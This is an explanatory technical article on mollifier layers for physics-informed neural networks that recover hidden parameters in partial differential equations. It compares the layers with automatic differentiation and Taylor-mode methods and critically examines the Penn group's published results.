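# Mollifier layers: a smoothing method for estimating hidden parameters in partial differential equations

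## Inverse problems and the networks used to solve them

Mollifier layers are a component for neural networks that estimate unknown quantities in partial differential equations, which describe heat flow, weather, the spread of chemicals and much else. These networks need the derivatives, or rates of change, of their own output, sometimes up to the fourth order. The usual method computes them by differentiating the network repeatedly. A mollifier layer instead computes weighted sums of nearby outputs, with weights that come from a smooth, bump-shaped function. *Mollifier Layers* (Bhartari, Vinayak and Shenoy, 2025) proposed the method and reported that it saves time and memory and recovers the unknown quantities more accurately.

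A partial differential equation (PDE) relates a quantity to its rates of change in space and time. Take a thin metal rod, and write u(t, x) for its temperature at time t and position x. The heat equation for the rod is

∂u/∂t = λ ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which one spot warms. The second derivative on the right measures how the spot's temperature differs from that of its surroundings. For a short distance h, it is close to [u(x+h) + u(x−h) − 2u(x)] / h². If the spot is at 20 degrees and the points one centimetre to either side are at 21 and 23, the formula gives 21 + 23 − 40 = 4 degrees per square centimetre. Multiplying this by the coefficient λ, the thermal diffusivity, gives the warming rate. Copper has a diffusivity of roughly 1 square centimetre per second, so a copper spot would warm by about 4 degrees a second. Wood's diffusivity is around a thousand times smaller, so a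 wooden spot would warm by only about 0.004 degrees a second.

On a flat plate heat flows in two directions, and the sum of the two second derivatives, the Laplacian ∇²u, replaces ∂²u/∂x². One of the test problems of Bhartari and colleagues is a plate whose temperature has settled down while a known source m keeps heating it:

0 = λ(x, y) ∇²u + m(x, y)

Here λ varies from place to place, as it would in a plate made of several materials. An unknown coefficient that varies over space or time is called a parameter field.

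Someone who knows the diffusivity λ, the source and the temperature along the edges can compute the temperature everywhere. This is the forward problem, which engineers solve routinely. The inverse problem is to find the diffusivity from measured temperatures. Shenoy, in Penn Engineering's *AI Method Tackles One of Science’s Hardest Math Problems* (2026), compares this to looking at ripples in a pond and working out where the pebble fell. The hidden coefficient is often what the scientist cares about. Shenoy's laboratory studies chromatin, the packed DNA in a cell's nucleus. Its researchers could see the structures under a microscope and model how they form, but had no reliable way to infer the rates of the chemical reactions behind them.

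The traditional approach to an inverse problem is to guess λ, solve the forward problem, compare the result with the measurements, adjust the guess and repeat. Each round requires a full forward solution. On a plate divided into 100 by 100 squares, λ can have 10,000 values to adjust. Bhartari and colleagues add that the problem gets harder when the parameter varies at fine scales or when measurements are sparse.

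### Why small measurement errors matter so much

Rearranging the plate equation gives λ = −m/∇²u, so one could estimate λ by differentiating the measured temperature twice and dividing −m by the result. However, differentiation amplifies measurement errors.

Suppose the measurements contain a small ripple, ε sin(kx), where ε is its height and 2π/k is the distance between crests. Each differentiation multiplies the height by k. The ripple changes the measured function by at most ε, but it changes the second derivative by up to εk² and the fourth by up to εk⁴. If k is large, a ripple too small to notice in the data can still swamp the derivatives.

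For example, suppose a rod has length 1, diffusivity 1 throughout, both ends at temperature 0, and a heat source m = π² sin(πx). Its steady temperature is then u = sin(πx), which peaks at 1 in the middle. The thermometers add an error of 0.001 sin(100x), whose amplitude is 0.1% of that peak.

| Number of differentiations | Largest value for the true temperature | Largest value for the error | Error relative to the truth |
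|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 2 | 9.87 | 10 | 101% |
| 4 | 97.4 | 100,000 | about 1,000 times |

Dividing m by these second derivatives gives a diffusivity of about 0.5 at x = 0.518 and about −71 at x = 0.487. The correct value at both points is 1, and a negative diffusivity would mean that heat flows from cold to hot. Between the two points, the computed second derivative passes through zero, so the estimate grows without bound. For a fourth-order equation, which contains fourth derivatives, the thermometers would have to be accurate to about one part in a hundred million to keep this ripple below 1% of the fourth derivative.

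Placing more thermometers along the rod can make the naive calculation worse, because closely spaced readings can pick up faster ripples. If the error in each reading stays the same, halving the spacing makes the worst error four times as large in the second derivative and sixteen times as large in the fourth.

Penn Engineering compares this effect to zooming in repeatedly on the slope of a jagged line, and attributes it to the way AI systems usually compute derivatives. The arithmetic above is more general, because any method that differentiates the rippled data exactly will get the same numbers, whether or not it uses a neural network. A method can avoid them only by differentiating something else, such as a smoothed version of the data.

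Following Jacques Hadamard's work in the early twentieth century, mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data changes the solution only a little. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Inverse problems can easily have more than one solution. For example, an unheated rod at an even temperature stays at that temperature whatever its diffusivity λ, so measuring its temperature can't determine λ. In practice, though, inverse problems more often fail the third condition, and tiny changes in the data produce huge changes in the solution.

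The forward calculation for the rod shows this too. Suppose a second rod has the same heat source but a diffusivity of 1/(1 + 0.5 sin(100x)), which swings between 0.67 and 2 about sixteen times along its length. The two materials are very different, yet the rods' steady temperatures differ by only about 0.0005. Heat flow divides the swings by roughly k², so the inverse calculation has to multiply by k² to recover them. With thermometers accurate to 0.001, nobody could tell the rods apart without averaging enough readings to bring the error well below this difference. The only alternative is to assume something in advance, most often that λ or u varies smoothly. Adding such an assumption is called regularisation, and nearly every practical method for inverse problems uses it in some form.

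### Physics-informed neural networks

A neural network can be treated here as a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a score called the loss. In 2019 Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis described the physics-informed neural network (PINN), whose loss combines the network's error in fitting data with its error in satisfying a known equation. For inverse problems, this removes the need for repeated forward solutions, because one training run fits u and λ together.

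Bhartari and colleagues write the equation in the general form ∂u/∂t + D[u, λ] = 0, where D is a combination of derivatives and parameters that depends on the problem. For the rod, D[u, λ] is −λ ∂²u/∂x².

1. Feed the network the coordinates of a point, t and x. It returns two numbers: û, its estimate of the measured quantity there, and λ̂, its estimate of the hidden parameter.
2. Compute the derivatives of û that appear in the equation. The standard tool is automatic differentiation (autodiff), which applies the chain rule to each operation in the network, and which becomes expensive when one needs high derivatives.
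3. Put û, λ̂ and the derivatives into the equation. Whatever is left over is the residual, f̂ = ∂û/∂t + D[û, λ̂]. It is zero wherever the estimates satisfy the equation exactly.
4. Repeat this over many points, work out the two losses below, and adjust the weights to lower their sum. Then go back to the start, usually thousands of times.

The data loss is the average squared gap between the network's estimate and the measurements:

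MSE_u = (1/N_u) Σᵢ |û(tᵢ, xᵢ) − u(tᵢ, xᵢ)|²

The residual loss is the average squared residual:

MSE_f = (1/N_f) Σⱼ |f̂(tⱼ, xⱼ)|²

The total loss is MSE_u + MSE_f, weighted equally. N_u is the number of measurements and N_f the number of grid points at which the equation should hold. These can differ because the equation can be checked at points without measurements, which is how a PINN fills in gaps in the data. Bhartari and colleagues began with a measurement at every grid point and later validated their models with measurements at only 10% of the points.

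Suppose that at some point on the rod the network's output has ∂û/∂t = 0.3 and ∂²û/∂x² = 0.5, and that λ̂ is 0.4. The residual is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum of squares. Raising λ̂ to 0.6 reduces the residual to zero. Training could also do this by changing the shape of û, but the data loss penalizes û for moving away from the measurements.

Neither loss contains a measurement of λ, because there are none. The estimate λ̂ enters only through the residual, where it multiplies a derivative of û, so an error in that derivative causes an error in λ̂. The data loss does little to prevent this. Suppose a PINN is given perfect measurements of the first rod above but learns the temperature and widely varying diffusivity of the second. Its residual is zero everywhere, because the second rod also obeys the heat equation, and its data loss is under one ten-millionth, yet its λ̂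 is wrong by up to a factor of two.

In practice a PINN often avoids such answers because networks tend to produce smooth functions, which acts as implicit regularisation. But Bhartari and colleagues point out that the same tendency makes it hard for a network to capture a parameter that changes sharply. The user also cannot directly control how much smoothing takes place, or at what scale.

### The Penn proposal and its publication

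Bhartari and colleagues change only the second step. They add a layer that convolves the network's output with a mollifier, which means it replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, using a smooth bump as the weights. To get a derivative, the layer uses the derivative of the bump as the weights, and since the bump has a simple formula, so do all its derivatives. The rest of the network can stay the same. The group tested the layer on first-, second- and fourth-order equations and then applied it to microscope images of chromatin. They report that it reduced memory use and training time six- to tenfold, gave better estimates of the hidden parameters, and was more resistant to noise. The reductions vary widely with the problem; on the first-order equation, adding the layer to a PINN cut both time and memory by only about a quarter. The group acknowledges that the results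 depend on the choice of bump and that the current version, which they tuned by hand, has limitations near the boundaries of the region.

According to Penn Engineering, the group first suspected the design of its networks and blamed autodiff only after much adjustment had failed to help. Ananyae Kumar Bhartari, a graduate of the university's master's programme in scientific computing, and Vinayak Vinayak, a doctoral candidate in materials science and engineering, share first authorship. Vivek Shenoy, a professor in Vinayak's department, is the senior author.

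They posted the preprint on 16 May 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepted the paper in March 2026. The published version, *Mollifier Layers* (Vinayak, Bhartari and Shenoy, 2026), lists Vinayak first and has the same abstract as the preprint. The university announced the work on 1 May 2026.

The journal's weekly digest of 15 March, TMLR (2026), lists the paper with a Journal-to-Conference certification, a label that TMLR introduced the previous October. According to TMLR's *Accepted papers*, the journal awards it based on whether the reviewers and the handling editor think the work would suit a joint track of the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. The authors may then ask to present at one of them. Under ICLR's rules for the track, the conference checks eligibility but does not review the paper again, the usual format is a poster, and the paper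 does not enter the proceedings. A place at NeurIPS therefore does not mean that the results passed a second peer review after TMLR's.

The authors chose to present the paper at NeurIPS, which lists it among 88 journal papers, 64 of them from TMLR, that it will host across Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in December (NeurIPS, 2026). As of 5 December 2026 the presentation had not yet taken place, since the main conference is scheduled for 8 to 10 December in Sydney and 9 to 11 December in the other two cities. TMLR links to code for many of the papers on its list, but not for this one.

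## Why repeated automatic differentiation is costly

Bhartari and colleagues argue that autodiff takes too much time and memory and gets high-order derivatives wrong. The first criticism holds for the way most people use autodiff, though more efficient ways exist. The evidence suggests that the errors in high-order derivatives come from the network rather than from the differentiation.

### Autodiff on a network with one neuron

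Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, û = v tanh(wx). The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and its slope at z is 1 − tanh²(z). With weights w = 2 and v = 3 and input x = 0.25, the computer evaluates the network in three operations:

1. z = wx = 0.5
2. a = tanh(z) = 0.462
3. û = va = 1.386

Along the way it records each operation, together with the numbers it will need to differentiate that operation. This record is the computational graph. To find dû/dx, reverse-mode autodiff starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying by one slope at a time:

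1. û changes 3 times as fast as a.
2. a changes 1 − 0.462² = 0.786 times as fast as z, so û changes 3 × 0.786 = 2.359 times as fast as z.
3. z changes 2 times as fast as x, so û changes 4.719 times as fast as x.

The same backward pass also gives the derivatives with respect to the weights, with little extra computation. For example, dû/dw is 2.359 × 0.25 = 0.590. Reverse mode therefore suits training, where one loss depends on thousands or millions of weights. In *Automatic Differentiation from Scratch*, Tahimi (2026) worked through a slightly larger network by hand and obtained the derivatives for all 22 of its weights and biases in a single pass.

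### Differentiating the derivative

The backward pass is ordinary arithmetic. It squares a, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by v and then by w. To get the second derivative, the computer records these operations too and runs another backward pass, starting from the first derivative, 4.719. This pass goes through the new record and then the old one, because both contain a. It returns −8.722, which matches the formula −2vw²a(1 − a²).

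Training adds one more level of differentiation. The residual contains derivatives of û, and the optimiser needs the residual's derivative with respect to each weight, so even a first-order equation requires differentiating a derivative. PyTorch, the library the Penn group used, keeps the record of a backward pass only if the user requests it. In Tahimi's example, omitting the request changes the loss gradient for one weight from −0.56 to +0.06. Training then moves that weight in the wrong direction, and PyTorch gives no error message. The heat equation requires two levels of differentiation for the Laplacian and a third for the weight gradients. A fourth-order equation requires five.

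Sources disagree about how fast the record grows. Tahimi counts one extra graph per order, so that a first-order equation takes about twice the memory of ordinary training and a second-order equation three times. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator*, find that the length of the computation doubles with each backward pass. Doubling is the better count, because the second backward pass goes through both the original graph and the record of the first backward pass, so its own record is about as long as the two combined. Over four orders, the graph grows to about 2, 4, 8 and 16 times its original length. Tahimi traced only a first-order equation, where both counts give the same result. In real programs, the graph can grow slightly less than this because some operations drop out. In the one-neuron network, for instance, the second backward pass skips the final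 multiplication û = va.

### What the Penn group measured

Bhartari and colleagues trained PINNs on their three test equations, once with the data loss alone and once with the residual loss added, and recorded the peak GPU memory.

| Equation | Order | Data loss only | Data and residual loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin (a velocity driven by an unknown force) | 1 | 0.17 GB | 0.21 GB | 0.04 GB |
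| Heat | 2 | 0.8 GB | 1.2 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Reaction–diffusion | 4 | 0.4 GB | 2.7 GB | 2.3 GB |

The pattern fits the theory, but the three rows are not a controlled comparison of derivative orders. The Langevin network has seven layers of 1,000 neurons, or about six million weights. In single precision, the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight take up about 0.1 GB, regardless of the loss. More than half of the 0.17 GB is therefore unrelated to the graph, so a small percentage increase is to be expected.

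The heat and reaction–diffusion networks are easier to compare because both have ten layers of 250 neurons and trained on batches of 2,500 points. The residual adds almost six times as much memory for the reaction–diffusion network as for the heat network. Doubling at each order would give about a fivefold rise, while adding one equal-sized graph per order would give a twofold rise. However, the data loss alone should need about the same memory in both networks, but one needed twice as much as the other, and the preprint doesn't explain why. The reaction–diffusion equation also has more terms, which lengthen the graph regardless of the equation's order.

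*A Computational Comparison of Fourier Spectral Differentiation and Spatial Automatic Differentiation* (2026) tested autodiff against a method that gets every spatial derivative from one Fourier transform of the network's output. Autodiff took more time and memory, and its disadvantage was larger for third- and fourth-order equations than for a second-order one. The number and type of terms also changed with the order, so the study does not attribute the growth to order alone.

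The Penn group also varied the depth of the PINN from 7 to 15 layers on the reaction–diffusion problem. Training with the full loss took much longer than training with the data loss alone, and the gap widened as the network got deeper. They describe the training time as growing faster than in proportion to depth, but the widening gap doesn't establish this, because the gap would also widen if both times were proportional to depth. For example, if the data loss took 7 minutes with 7 layers and 15 minutes with 15, and the full loss always took ten times as long, the gap would widen from 63 minutes to 135. By Shi and colleagues' operation counts, the work grows exponentially with the order of the derivative but only linearly with the number of layers. Depth still matters in practice, because every extra layer adds to a graph that repeated differentiation has already made many times larger.

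### Is autodiff inaccurate?

Bhartari and colleagues write that repeated autodiff is prone to rounding errors. Their main evidence is that a PINN trained on the reaction–diffusion problem produced a Laplacian whose correlation with the true one was only 0.21. On the heat equation, the correlation was 0.16. The abstract of the published version still states that repeated autodiff "produces inaccurate high-order derivatives".

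Other researchers routinely call autodiff exact, as *Neural PDE Solvers with Physics Constraints* (2025) does. Both descriptions can seem right because they refer to different functions. Autodiff returns the derivative of the network's function, up to rounding, but the scientist wants the derivative of the true temperature or concentration. A poor result can come from rounding, a network that fits the values well but the curvature badly, or a network that has fitted noise in the data.

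Repeated automatic differentiation introduces rounding errors, but they are usually small. Schettini Gherardini (2026), in *A user's guide to PINNs in geometric analysis*, computed the same second-order residual in four ways, including nested reverse-mode autodiff. In double precision (about sixteen digits), all four agreed to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ on a residual that reached about 53. In single precision, rounding in the second derivatives kept the residual from falling below about 10⁻⁴, even at a true solution. Tahimi adds that single precision loses digits when a neuron saturates, meaning tanh is so close to ±1 that its slope is nearly zero. Both recommend double precision for this kind of work.

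An error of that size matters to someone who needs a very accurate solution, but it can't plausibly explain a correlation of 0.21. If the PINN's Laplacian were the true Laplacian plus some unrelated error, the error would have to vary about 4.7 times as much as the true Laplacian. Single-precision arithmetic makes relative errors of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation, so these would have to grow by a factor of tens of millions. The Laplacian also requires only two differentiations, even though the full equation is fourth-order.

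Bad curvature is a much more likely cause. An extreme case is a network built from ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If such a network takes x directly as its input, its graph consists of straight pieces. With enough pieces, it can follow a temperature curve as closely as needed, but its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corners, where it does not exist. Autodiff correctly returns zero, which is useless for estimating diffusivity. Bhartari and colleagues used tanh for the two problems that need a Laplacian, so their networks have curvature, but nothing ensures that the curvature is right. In the earlier two-rod example, a PINN could get the curvature wrong and still have almost no loss.

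Fitting noise would do similar damage, but it seems a less likely explanation for the 0.21 because the reaction–diffusion data were simulated and the preprint mentions no added measurement noise.

The correlation therefore shows that the trained PINN's curvature was largely unrelated to the true curvature. It does not show that autodiff miscalculated the PINN's curvature, because the group did not compare autodiff with another way of differentiating the same trained network. A simple test would be to recompute the Laplacian in double precision, or to estimate it from closely spaced double-precision outputs. If the values barely change, rounding did not cause the mismatch. A correlation also cannot show whether the Laplacian has the right size, because a Laplacian ten times too large everywhere would still have a correlation of 1 with the true one.

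One of the group's own results is also evidence against autodiff being the main problem. The group attached a mollifier layer to PirateNet, a network designed to make deep PINNs easier to train, so that it no longer computed its Laplacian by autodiff. On the heat equation, its Laplacian still had a correlation of only 0.23 with the truth. The mollified PINN reached 0.99 on the same problem, so smoothing can help a great deal, but probably because it changes the function. Exact differentiation of the same smoothed function would give the same Laplacian.

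### Cheaper ways to get the same derivatives

Nested autodiff takes more and more computation because each new derivative requires running backwards through a longer record. Taylor mode instead carries the derivatives forward through the network along with the values. For a second derivative of the one-neuron network, each step handles the value and its first and second derivatives with respect to x.

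| Step | Value | First derivative | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiply by w = 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Apply tanh | 0.462 | 1.573 | −2.907 |
| Multiply by v = 3 | 1.386 | 4.719 | −8.722 |

Only the tanh step needs a new rule. Its second derivative is tanh″(z) × (z′)² + tanh′(z) × z″, which here is −0.727 × 4 + 0.786 × 0. The answers are the same as before, but the program never builds a graph of a graph. Training still needs one backward pass through an ordinary computation to get the gradients for the weights.

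According to *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020), which came with a JAX implementation, the computation required by Taylor mode grows roughly as the square of the derivative order k, while that required by naive nesting grows exponentially. The orders that matter here are low, and k² and 2^k are equal at k = 2 and k = 4, so measurements are needed to determine which method is faster for the heat or reaction–diffusion equation.

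Dangel, Zeinhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Taylor Mode Automatic Differentiation*, found that plain Taylor mode was often no better than nested autodiff. For the Laplacian of a network with 50 inputs, JAX's Taylor mode was 50% slower. Plain Taylor mode carries a separate second derivative for each input direction and adds them up at the end. The forward Laplacian, which Ruichen Li and colleagues developed for quantum physics, carries only their sum, which is all a Laplacian needs. With D inputs, this reduces the quantities carried through each step from 1 + 2D to 2 + D. As *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) notes, the forward Laplacian applies only to equations whose second derivatives appear as a Laplacian, over all or some of the inputs. Dangel and colleagues' collapsed Taylor mode extends the method to other linear combinations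 of derivatives, including fourth-order ones.

They measured how much time and training memory each additional data point required on a GPU. The biharmonic operator in the table is the Laplacian of the Laplacian.

| Method | Laplacian: time | Laplacian: memory | Biharmonic: time | Biharmonic: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested autodiff | 0.61 ms | 4.4 MiB | 1.3 ms | 7.9 MiB |
| Plain Taylor mode | 0.60 ms | 5.5 MiB | 0.98 ms | 12 MiB |
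| Collapsed Taylor mode | 0.33 ms | 3.6 MiB | 0.86 ms | 9.3 MiB |

Collapsed Taylor mode was the fastest in both cases, but for the biharmonic operator it used more memory than nesting. The nested version had an advantage there because it computed the operator in two stages, as the Laplacian of a Laplacian. Dangel and colleagues report that applying collapsed Taylor mode in the same two stages was the most efficient, with roughly threefold better time and memory. For the Penn group's problems, the saving from collapsing itself would be modest, because with two inputs it reduces the number of quantities carried for a Laplacian only from five to four.

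The stochastic Taylor derivative estimator of Shi and colleagues is for equations with very many inputs. It runs Taylor mode along a random sample of directions and scales up the result, which is correct on average. They report a speed-up of more than 1,000 times and the solution of an equation in a million dimensions in 8 minutes on one GPU. They measured the speed-up against an older sampling method in PyTorch, and much of it came from rewriting that method in JAX and running it in parallel. Against the improved baseline, the estimator was up to ten times faster and used at most a quarter of the memory. At 100 dimensions, the forward Laplacian was nearly twice as fast as the estimator. *STDE++* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds formulas that need less computation for mixed derivatives, such as one derivative in x and one in y. Random sampling helps little when there are only one or two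 inputs, as in the Penn tests.

Several 2026 papers come closer to those tests. Schettini Gherardini trained networks with two inputs on a second-order geometric equation. Replacing nested autodiff with a hand-written form of Taylor mode cut a training step on a laptop from 427 to 18 milliseconds, and compiling the program cut it to 9. The nested version was naive, using sixteen backward passes per residual evaluation, so a more careful baseline would narrow the gap. *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a closed formula for the Laplacian was about 15 to 30 times faster than reverse-mode autodiff with two inputs. A full training step would gain less, since that figure covers only the Laplacian. *Verified residual-specific explicit derivative kernels for physics-informed learning and discretized PDE adjoints* (2026) compared methods over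 1,000 complete training steps in JAX. Taylor mode removed part of nesting's overhead, and derivative code written for the specific equation removed more.

Bhartari and colleagues don't compare their layer with any of these methods. Their discussion of alternatives to autodiff covers finite differences (derivatives estimated from neighbouring values), spectral methods and networks built for one type of equation, but not Taylor mode. Their six- to tenfold savings are therefore relative to nested autodiff, the most common method but not the most efficient. Schettini Gherardini's 24-fold gain from Taylor mode is larger, while the roughly 1.5- to 2-fold speed-ups in Dangel and colleagues' table are much smaller. The networks, equations and hardware all differ, so these figures can't show whether a mollifier layer would outperform a good Taylor-mode program on the Penn problems. Testing this would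 require training the same PINN both ways on the same GPU. The exact methods probably wouldn't improve the Laplacian correlations much, because they compute the same derivatives as nested autodiff.

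## How a mollifier layer computes derivatives

In a mollified model, the network produces a raw output, ĝ. The mollifier layer takes a weighted average of ĝ to get û, the estimate of the temperature. The equation uses the derivatives of û.

### The bump

The averaging weights come from a mollifier, a tool for turning a rough function into a smooth one close to it. Friedrichs introduced mollifiers in *The identity of weak and strong extensions of differential operators* (1944) to prove that two ways of extending differentiation to functions with corners and jumps agree. One takes limits of the derivatives of smooth functions, and the other defines a derivative through its averages against smooth functions. Sergei Sobolev had used similar averages in 1938. According to the mathematician Peter Lax, the name began as a joke. Friedrichs asked a colleague, Donald Flanders, what to call the smoothing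 operator, and Flanders, whose friends called him Moll, suggested naming it after himself.

The usual choice of bump is

η(x) = exp(−1/(1 − x²)) for |x| < 1, and 0 elsewhere

It is 0.368 high in the middle, 0.264 halfway to the edge and only 0.005 at x = 0.9. The area under it is about 0.444. In the lecture notes *Function spaces*, the standard mollifier is this bump multiplied by a constant that makes the total weight one. In one dimension, the version with radius δ is

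η_δ(x) = η(x/δ) / (0.444 δ)

Halving δ makes the bump half as wide and twice as high, so the total weight stays at one.

A mollifier has to be smooth because the layer differentiates it as many times as the equation requires. All derivatives of the exponential bump are zero at x = ±1, so it joins the zero part smoothly. The mollifier also has to be zero outside a small region so that each average involves only a few nearby points. Its weights are non-negative and add up to one, so û always lies between the smallest and largest raw outputs in the window. A concentration therefore can't become negative unless the raw output does.

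Bhartari and colleagues add that non-negative weights reduce cancellation errors, which arise when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. This is true of û but not of its derivatives. The derivative of a constant field is zero, so the weights for any derivative must sum to zero, which requires both positive and negative weights.

### Moving the derivative onto the bump

In one dimension, the smoothed output is the convolution û = ĝ * η_δ, or written out,

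û(x) = ∫ ĝ(m) η_δ(x − m) dm

Here m runs over the points in the window around x. Moving x by a small distance s slides the window along but leaves ĝ(m) alone, so

[û(x + s) − û(x)] / s = ∫ ĝ(m) [η_δ(x + s − m) − η_δ(x − m)] / s dm

As s shrinks to zero, the fraction inside the integral becomes the derivative of the bump:

û′(x) = ∫ ĝ(m) η_δ′(x − m) dm

By repeating this argument, we get the nth derivative of û by convolving ĝ with the nth derivative of η_δ. In two dimensions, the Laplacian of û is ĝ convolved with the Laplacian of η_δ. A single convolution therefore both smooths the signal and measures its change, although Penn Engineering describes the layer as doing these one after the other.

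The layer does not require ĝ to have derivatives. For example, a network can build ĝ(x) = |x| from two ReLU neurons, and autodiff gives this function a second derivative of zero on both sides of the corner. Smoothing spreads the curvature that autodiff misses over the width of the kernel, so the second derivative becomes 2η_δ(x), a bump of height 1.66/δ centred on the corner. The area of the bump is 2, which equals the rise in the slope of |x| from −1 to 1.

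If ĝ has a derivative, integrating by parts gives û′ = ĝ′ * η_δ. The boundary terms are zero because the bump is zero at the ends of the window. So û′ is a local average of the slopes that autodiff would return.

### The algorithm

For a given equation, training goes as follows.

1. Choose a grid spacing h and a kernel width δ. Work out the kernel weights for η_δ and for each of its derivatives that the equation needs. These numbers stay fixed throughout training.
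2. Evaluate the network at every grid point to get the raw output ĝ and the parameter estimate λ̂.
3. Convolve ĝ with η_δ to get û, and with the derivatives of η_δ to get the derivatives of û.
4. Compute the data loss and the residual loss from û, its derivatives and λ̂, as in any PINN.
5. Run one backward pass to find how the total loss depends on each network weight, adjust the weights, and go back to step 2.

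Step 5 is ordinary autodiff. The layer replaces autodiff only for the derivatives with respect to position and time, although the preprint's abstract describes it as a module that "replaces autodiff with convolutional operations". The backward pass through the layer is simple because a convolution on a grid is a weighted sum, and the slope of a weighted sum with respect to one of its inputs is that input's kernel weight. The pass then goes back through the network once. A fourth-order equation needs more sets of kernel weights than a first-order one, but no nested passes through the network.

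The data loss compares the data with the smoothed output û, not the raw output ĝ. Averaging flattens peaks, so training makes ĝ overshoot the peaks in the data until û fits them.

### From an integral to a sum

A computer has ĝ only at the grid points, so it must replace each integral with a sum, and the result depends on the rule it uses. Bhartari and colleagues cite an appendix for their integration method, but in the preprint that appendix instead covers the network's input features, the optimiser and the learning rate. The simplest rule is to sample the kernel at each grid point, multiply by the raw output there and by h, and add up the results, but this gives wrong derivatives when the kernel is narrow.

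Suppose the kernel's radius is three grid steps, so it spans seven points, including the two at the edges where the bump is zero. The table gives the weights from plain sampling, divided by a constant that makes the smoothing weights add up to one. Slopes are per grid step.

| Steps from centre | Smoothing weight | Slope weight | Slope weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.1226 | −0.1766 | −0.2098 |
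| −1 | 0.2409 | −0.0677 | −0.0805 |
| 0 | 0.2730 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2409 | 0.0677 | 0.0805 |
| 2 | 0.1226 | 0.1766 | 0.2098 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the raw outputs are 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26 degrees, rising by 2 degrees per step. The smoothed value in the middle is correctly 20. The computed slope is 0.1766 × (24 − 16) + 0.0677 × (22 − 18) = 1.68 degrees per step, which is 84% of the true value.

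The error comes from sampling the bump's slope too coarsely, since the exact integral would give 2. The bump is steepest about 2.3 steps from its centre, but the nearest samples are at 2 steps, just before the steepest point, and at 3 steps, where they are zero. More training wouldn't fix this, because the data loss keeps û close to the measurements. The slope that goes into the equation is then 16% too small, and the error ends up in λ̂.

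Dividing the slope weights by 0.842 before training starts fixes this. The slope is then 0.2098 × 8 + 0.0805 × 4 = 2.00. The rescaled weights are exact for parabolas as well as straight lines, because the weights on the two sides are equal and opposite. Another option is to smooth first and then take the difference between neighbouring smoothed values, which here gives (22 − 18)/2 = 2. The preprint's main error bound applies to this variant rather than to the sampled kernel.

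Plain sampling is much less accurate for second derivatives, which the heat equation needs. The second derivative of the bump is negative in the middle and positive only beyond 0.76 of the radius, where it has a tall, narrow spike on each side. A seven-point kernel misses both spikes, so all its weights are negative or zero and it can't measure curvature. The next table shows what plain sampling returns for kernels of different widths on a level field and at the lowest point of the parabola x²/2, whose second derivative is 1. The grid spacing for the level field is 1 centimetre.

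| Radius in grid steps | Points | Slope of a line (true value 1) | Second derivative of the parabola (true value 1) | Second derivative of a level 20 degrees (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.84 | −0.55 | −9.2 |
| 5 | 11 | 1.03 | 0.14 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 21 | 1.004 | 1.25 | 0.12 |

With seven points, the layer computes a curvature of −9.2 degrees per square centimetre for a rod at a uniform 20 degrees, as if every spot on it were hotter than its surroundings. For a plate at a uniform temperature, the round two-dimensional bump with the same radius gives a Laplacian of about −16 instead of zero. Even with 21 points, the computed curvature of the parabola is off by a quarter.

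Rescaling alone can't fix this, because no factor turns −9.2 into zero. The weights must first add up to zero. Integrating the bump's second derivative over the grid cell around each point, instead of sampling it at the point, is one way to ensure this. The integral of η_δ″ over a cell is η_δ′ at one end minus η_δ′ at the other. These terms cancel when the cells are added together, so a level field gets a second derivative of exactly zero. The seven-point kernel then gives 1.22 for the parabola, and dividing by 1.22 corrects the scale. None of this requires extra evaluations of the network.

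It's unclear whether the Penn results contain errors of this kind. The preprint lists the radius of a seven-point kernel for all three test problems, but it doesn't say that the heat and reaction–diffusion tests used that size, and it doesn't give the rule for the sums. A small demonstration on a forward problem used eleven points with a radius of five steps. A high correlation with the true Laplacian wouldn't rule out these errors, since correlation doesn't depend on magnitude. For a temperature of sin(πx), even all-negative weights would give a perfect correlation, because the true second derivative is a negative multiple of the temperature.

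The preprint's formulas for the bump are slightly inconsistent. The appendix on convergence scales the bump to the kernel width and normalises it, while the one on weak forms scales it without normalising. Omitting the normalising constant does no harm if the same constant is missing from û and all its derivatives, because the network can learn a larger or smaller ĝ to compensate. The appendix that lists the kernels omits the scaling as well as the constant. Read literally, with a radius of 0.15, its exponential bump would fall only from 0.368 in the middle to 0.360 at the edge and then drop straight to zero, so this is probably a slip in the notation. The same appendix gives the radius of the seven-point kernel for the Langevin problem as 0.3, which is another slip, because three steps of 0.01 make 0.03.

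### Grids and edges

An ordinary PINN can check the equation at any scattered set of points, because autodiff needs only the point itself. A mollifier layer also needs the raw output at all the neighbouring points. On a regular grid this adds little computation, because all the windows that contain a point reuse the same network evaluation. At an isolated point in two dimensions, a seven-by-seven kernel would need 49 evaluations to produce one value of û. Training on small batches has the same problem unless each batch is a connected patch of the grid. Measurements between grid points need either interpolation or small grids of their own.

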